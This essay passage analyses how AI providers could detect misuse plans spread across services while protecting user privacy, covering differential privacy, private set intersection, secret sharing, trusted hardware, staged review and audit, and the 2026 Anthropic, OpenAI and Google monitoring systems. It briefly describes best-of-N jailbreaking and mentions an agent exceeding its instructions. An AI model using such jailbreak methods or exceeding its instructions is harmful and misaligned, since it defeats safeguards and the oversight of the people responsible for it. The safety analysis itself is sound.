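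The theory also gives less assurance for groups. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the model's average error on outliers exceeds its average error on normal data. When the training data contains $k$ outliers, the formula for this bound subtracts $2(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)$. With ten outliers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it subtracts about 3.4. The difference in error can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. This is again due to group privacy, because a larger group of outliers can jointly influence the model more.

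The attacker's images were also easier to find than the planners' steps would be, because every altered image had a false label. A model trained on single requests would classify supplier enquiries, freight bookings and payment pages as normal, with or without DP. A model trained on whole account histories might flag the combination, but only if all three steps were in one history.

Du and colleagues protect only the training data. The trained model then checks each new record for anomalies with no privacy guarantee for that record. The method is therefore useful to a provider that can already read its records, but it gives an overseer with only aggregate access no new way to find a plan.

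### Who decides who loses protection?

All the definitions that withdraw protection require someone to decide who loses it. In protected DP, someone must define what makes a person a target, and in sensitive privacy, someone must choose the anomaly rule, $\beta$ and $m$. These choices can expose innocent people even if the mathematics is correct.

Kearns and colleagues reply that debates about privacy too often treat it as all or nothing. They argue that few people would say actual terrorists have the same right to privacy as everyone else. They leave the decision about whom to protect to law, policy or choice, and their guarantee applies once that decision is made. Lawfare's *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys with Minimal Harm* values this work for making the trade-off explicit, but calls it a proof of concept that doesn't fully solve the practical problem.

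This reply is reasonable when a court has already identified a suspect and a reliable check exists. It is weaker when an AI provider writes its own definition of a target and searches its customers' records. Protected DP would still hold even if that definition covered journalists or political opponents.

Asif and colleagues defend weaker protection for some records by pointing out that the GDPR allows people to lose privacy over illegal activity. But their rule depends on how unusual a record is, not on whether anyone broke the law. In their cancer example, they say that patients with benign tumours need protection. Patients with malignant tumours could then lose protection, though they have done nothing wrong and may have more reason to want privacy.

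Other researchers have made the opposite choice with outlier privacy, a definition that gives unusual records stronger protection than the rest. Asif and colleagues object that this makes anomalies even harder to find than under ordinary DP. That is a good reason to reject it for fraud detection, but it doesn't settle whether someone with an unusual record deserves less privacy.

Sensitive privacy also makes it harder to tell users what protection they have. A provider that uses ordinary DP can promise everyone the same epsilon before it collects any data. Under sensitive privacy, a user's protection depends on how many other people have similar records, so the provider can't tell a new customer whether the full guarantee will apply.

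## Linking records under restricted access

Protected DP and sensitive privacy both assume that one organisation already holds everyone's records. Cryptography and special hardware can sometimes link records without any one organisation holding them all. Suppose a different provider serves each of the three sectors, and all three use the same account identifiers. Each provider has a list of the 10,000 accounts that performed the step in its sector, and none will show its list to the others. They want to know how many accounts are on all three lists, which would be about one without the plan and about 11 with it.

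### Hiding the lists and limiting the answer

To protect users, nobody should be able to read another provider's list during the calculation, and the published count should reveal very little about any one account. Differential privacy is designed to meet the second requirement.

An exact count can reveal what a customer did even when providers can't see each other's lists. If provider A wants to know whether one of its customers also performed the steps at B and C, it can submit a list with that customer's identifier and 9,999 invented ones. If the exact count is 1, A knows the customer did. If the count included noise at $\varepsilon = 1$, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would detect the customer at most 0.27 per cent of the time.

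Noise doesn't hide the lists from whoever adds it either, because they could read all three first. Google's paper *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* therefore requires, in addition to the guarantee on the output, that the company running the system see no individual data or intermediate results.

### Matching masked lists

Private set intersection is a family of methods for finding the items that several lists have in common. The providers can't simply exchange hashes, which are scrambled versions of the identifiers, because the same identifier always gives the same hash. Anyone could hash all million identifiers and look up the matches.

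One solution is for each provider to add a secret mask. Let $h(x)$ be the hash of account $x$, treated as a number, and let $p$ be a very large prime. Provider A raises every hash on its list to a secret power $k_A$ and keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. B and C do the same with their own secret powers. Nobody can feasibly work out a secret power from the results, and the order of the masks makes no difference:

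$$\left(h(x)^{k_A}\right)^{k_B} \equiv \left(h(x)^{k_B}\right)^{k_A} \pmod p.$$

A sends its masked list to B, which adds its own mask, shuffles the list and passes it to C. C adds the last mask and shuffles again. The lists from B and C are each masked and shuffled by the other two providers in the same way. An account then has the same value on every list that includes it, so the providers can count the values that appear three times. Because of the shuffling, A can't trace a match back to one of its customers unless B and C both help.

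This simple version reveals a little more than the three-way count, because the providers also learn that each pair of lists has about 100 accounts in common. More elaborate versions can hide the pair counts and add noise to the result. Every version needs a value that all the providers record the same way. If one provider stores a delivery address as "12 High St" and another as "12 High Street", the masked values won't match.

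### Calculating with secret shares

Secure multiparty computation can calculate almost anything from data that several parties keep hidden from one another. For each account, provider A writes 1 if the account performed A's step and 0 if it didn't. It then splits this entry into three random-looking numbers, called shares, whose sum leaves the entry as the remainder when divided by a prime. With the prime 101, the entry 1 could become 40, 75 and 88, which add up to 203 and leave a remainder of 1. A keeps one share and sends one each to B and C, and any two shares give no information about the entry without the third.

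The providers can add hidden numbers by adding their own shares. Multiplying takes more work, but they need it here because an account performed all three steps only if the product of its three entries is 1. To multiply two hidden numbers $x$ and $y$, they use shares of two random numbers $u$ and $v$ and of their product $w$, prepared in advance so that no provider knows the numbers themselves. They reveal only the differences $d = x-u$ and $e = y-v$, which look random because $u$ and $v$ are random. Then

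$$xy = w + dv + eu + de.$$

Each provider can calculate its share of the right-hand side, since $d$ and $e$ are now public. The calculation takes two multiplications per account, or two million for the whole population. The providers add up the shares, add noise while the total is still hidden, and reveal only the noisy count. An analyst can detect the ten planners from this count as reliably as if one organisation had held all three lists.

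Google's researchers note that multiparty systems need advanced coordination and are vulnerable to fabricated inputs. A provider could also leave the planners off its list. Cryptography hides the inputs but can't verify that they are true or complete.

### Trusted hardware

The providers could instead send encrypted lists to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. A program inside decrypts and joins the lists, adds noise to the count and releases only the noisy count. Before sending anything, each provider uses remote attestation to check which program is running. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes this check. The hardware signs a digest, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, and the provider compares this digest with the one for the program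 it expects.

Ordinary software can run inside the hardware's protected area, so the program can treat "High St" and "High Street" as a probable match. But the providers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. Shiina and colleagues point out that the protected area doesn't by itself stop a program from sending data over the network or writing it to disk. Google's researchers add that the operator may still learn something from side channels, such as the length of encrypted data, how long a calculation takes and the pattern of memory access, which their system doesn't yet prevent.

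Google already uses such a system in production. Devices upload encrypted data, a language model inside the trusted hardware sorts it into categories, and Google receives noisy totals. In one case, the model sorted transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. The privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately, and the system resets the model after each one so that nothing carries over to the next. The system therefore never compares the steps of a plan if they arrive in separate uploads.

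Google's researchers plan to attach a pseudonymous identifier to each upload so that the hardware could gather each user's data over a set period before counting. The system could then check whether a user performed all three steps and release only the noisy number of users who did. But if the period were a week, a plan with one step per week would still go undetected. The count in the example would also require the identifier to be the same across providers.

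### From a count to names

With any of these tools, the providers can learn, without building a central log, that about 11 accounts performed all three steps. They can also release those accounts' identifiers, as private set intersection normally does. Every account holder on the list, including anyone who matched by coincidence, would then lose their privacy to whoever read it.

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, a procedure that named a planner's account 99 per cent of the time would also have to name it at least 97 per cent of the time if the account had no records. A useful list of names therefore can't meet this guarantee. The providers can only decide who may see the list, and on what grounds.

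### The prize challenges

The UK and US governments have paid for research on a similar problem in banking. In 2022 they launched prize challenges with a combined pool of $1.6 million, according to the UK government. One track covered financial crime and the other covered pandemic infection risk. NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* reports that 76 entries competed in the first phase and 12 technical papers shared $157,000. The White House (2023) announced the final winners in March 2023.

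Contestants had to use federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model while keeping their own records. According to DrivenData, the competition platform, "blue teams" built the systems and "red teams" then attacked them to test the privacy protection. This tests privacy more rigorously than relying on a developer's own assurance. A University of Cambridge team was joint UK winner on financial crime with a system for detecting potentially anomalous payments.

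The prize figures measure interest in the technology, not its success against criminals. Project Aurora gives a better idea of how much protecting records weakens detection. When BIS protected the pooled cross-border records, detection weakened only slightly. The Cambridge system also looks for anomalies, but the planners' requests are ordinary.

### Staged access

An overseer can limit the harm from naming accounts by requiring a reason before each closer look. Suppose 500 accounts carry out the plan instead of ten, in addition to the usual 10,000 in each sector.

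The process starts with an alarm on aggregate data. The freight total rises by 500, about five times its usual variation, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 detects the increase about 97 per cent of the time. At this point the overseer has seen only the total, and a trade fair or a holiday could explain the increase.

The alarm justifies one narrow linked query. The providers use shares or trusted hardware to count the accounts that performed all three steps that month. The count is close to 501, far too many for chance or privacy noise to explain, even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An approved list of permitted queries would prevent staff from using the alarm as an excuse to search for something else.

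Next, someone outside the investigating team authorises a review of perhaps 20 matching accounts, chosen at random. If only planners combine the steps, nearly all 20 histories will belong to them. If 200 importers also combine the steps each month, about 14 of the 20 will belong to planners and six to importers. The reviewers should be able to stop there if the histories look innocent.

The last stage is an audit of the reviewers. Each time a reviewer opens a record, the reason must be logged in an entry the reviewer can't alter. Someone independent, who doesn't work for the head of the investigation, has to read these entries, or the log won't protect anyone from unjustified searches.

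Shiina and colleagues propose a stronger version in which users can check for themselves. Their system, CORDE, runs an AI service in trusted hardware. Before any data derived from a user leaves, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read. The log runs in separate trusted hardware. A dishonest provider might keep two logs and show users the clean one, so CORDE ties the AI service to one log's cryptographic key, and users check that they are reading that log. On a test in which an AI agent often calls outside services, the extra recording lengthened tasks by 0.44 per cent.

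CORDE tracks each user's data separately and doesn't combine it across users, so it couldn't run the linked query itself. Its log also creates a problem for investigators, because a planner who can see every disclosure immediately will learn of the review and may abandon the accounts. Delaying the notice would avoid this but break CORDE's promise that a user who asks for the log always gets a complete one.

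### When the alarm stays silent

If the usual 10,000 include only ten planners, the sector totals do not change. The alarm fires only at its false-alarm rate, once in 1,000 months, and nobody runs the linked query that would have exposed the planners. Better cryptography at the later stages would not help detect the plan, because the plan never reaches those stages.

The overseer could use the linked count as the alarm. This works only for combinations someone has thought to check, and each new count adds to epsilon.

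Leads from outside can bypass the first stage. A victim may report a break-in, as Hugging Face did, or a supplier may notice that several new customers have given it the same false company number. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials taken from its business customers. A company that finds unfamiliar requests on its bill can alert the provider before any statistic changes. Such reports should go directly to the narrow query, with the same authorisation and audit as before. But if a plan harms nobody until its final step, a victim's report may come too late to stop it.

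Random checks don't depend on an alarm or a complaint, but they are a poor way to find something so rare. Reviewing 1,000 random accounts a month gives a 1 per cent chance of opening at least one of the ten planners' accounts. For a 50 per cent chance, reviewers would have to open about 67,000 accounts, nearly all of them innocent. A reviewer who opened a planner's account would still have to notice something wrong in three ordinary requests.

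Random checks are better at showing how much common abuse the alarms miss. If reviewers find no abuse in 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the abuse they would recognise affects less than 0.3 per cent of accounts. In a population of a million accounts, almost 3,000 could still be affected.

### Monitoring systems introduced in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced forms of restricted access in 2026, mainly for business customers who don't want an AI company to keep their data. In June, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt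 in the hope that one will work.

By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Automated systems look for signs of harm, and a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. This closely matches the last two stages described above, but it has no aggregate first stage, because the automated systems examine the content itself. They are therefore better able to spot a plan whose steps leave the totals unchanged, if they can recognise how the steps combine.

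Many customers objected to this policy. Willing reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models under it and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement in which customers store the data themselves. The replacement entered public beta on 23 November, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

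*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) describes a new system in which the customer still has to keep the data for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer receives the details and decides how to respond. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the data behind it.

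OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and reports only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI. OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned a wider release from September.

| System | Where the content is | What it can compare | What the AI company sees |
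|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Many requests within 30 days | Flagged content, through approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | The customer's stored requests | An alert without content |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Related interactions | Category and severity |
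| Google's analytics system | Encrypted uploads, readable only inside trusted hardware | Nothing across uploads | Noisy totals |

Both customer-controlled systems can link steps across separate requests without giving the AI company a readable log. This is an advance for finding a rogue employee, a stolen account or an agent that exceeds its instructions inside one company, but it helps less with a plan spread over several companies. If the ten planners work through ten customers of Anthropic, their records are in ten separate stores. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but it doesn't specify whether interactions from different customers can count as related.

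The arrangement also relies on the customer being honest. If the customer's own management is behind the plan, the detailed alert goes to the planners, while the AI company receives a warning that it can't investigate. The company could still suspend the account, but it couldn't reconstruct what the account did unless the customer chose to share the content.

Both systems also have gaps in coverage. Exame reports that Anthropic's system doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch processing results or sessions of its managed agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, where the promise to keep no data never applied.

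### The case against linked logs

The objections to a central store of linked records apply even if you trust the people who set it up. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that conversations with AI may be among "the most personally sensitive accounts you’ll ever have" and compares them with talking to a doctor or a lawyer (Altman, 2025). Linking these conversations across providers would make them even more revealing.

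A breach is the most obvious danger. Someone who breaks into a central log gets all three steps for every account, while someone who breaks into provider B gets only freight bookings. With masked lists and secret shares, a break-in at one provider still exposes only that provider's records, because the linking adds no new readable store. Customer-held storage also limits the damage from any single break-in, but relies on each customer to guard its own data. None of these designs protects the records a provider already keeps for its own purposes, and trusted hardware protects the joined lists only as long as nobody finds a way into it.

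Linked records are also easier to re-identify, because a linked history has more attributes than any of its parts. The European data protection board's warning about detailed record-level data therefore applies especially to them. In the example with 50 sectors, someone who knows three sectors that a person used in a given month would find, on average, only one other account with the same three, so removing names from the log would protect that person very little. Releasing the histories for review allows this kind of re-identification, which releasing only a noisy count would prevent. Summaries can be a target too. *CLIOPATRA*, a 2026 paper, is about extracting private information from insights into language model use.

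A log built to find dangerous plans could also be used for other purposes, because it would interest advertisers, employers, divorce lawyers and police forces investigating minor offences. The GDPR generally forbids companies from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but a company or a government can change its rules once the data exists. Anthropic changed its retention policy twice within three months, first to keep more data and then to keep less.

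Google's design sets technical limits on how uploaded data can be used. Each upload carries a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the privacy parameters they must use, and the device checks that this policy is in a public log before it sends anything. The hardware releases the decryption keys only to those programs and erases the keys after a set time. These limits make later misuse much harder, but they also block legitimate investigations. An overseer who thinks of a new combination of steps in June can't search for it in uploads from May unless the policies on those uploads already allowed that search. Secure computation is more flexible because the providers can agree on a new question at any time, but this means it protects users from a new purpose only if at least one provider refuses.

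The designs do least to limit the provider's power over users. A suspension can cut a small business off from a tool it depends on, and the business may not know which of its requests caused it. In OpenAI's system, a customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant content, so an importer flagged by mistake may have to give up some privacy to show that it did nothing wrong. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges of such architectures.

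Large customers have had far more say in these rules than individuals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector group spent months working with Anthropic on who holds the data and the keys, and when a human may look. The group includes security chiefs from Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large banks. Anthropic's consumer users got no comparable choice, because the company already kept their conversations and its June policy did not change that.
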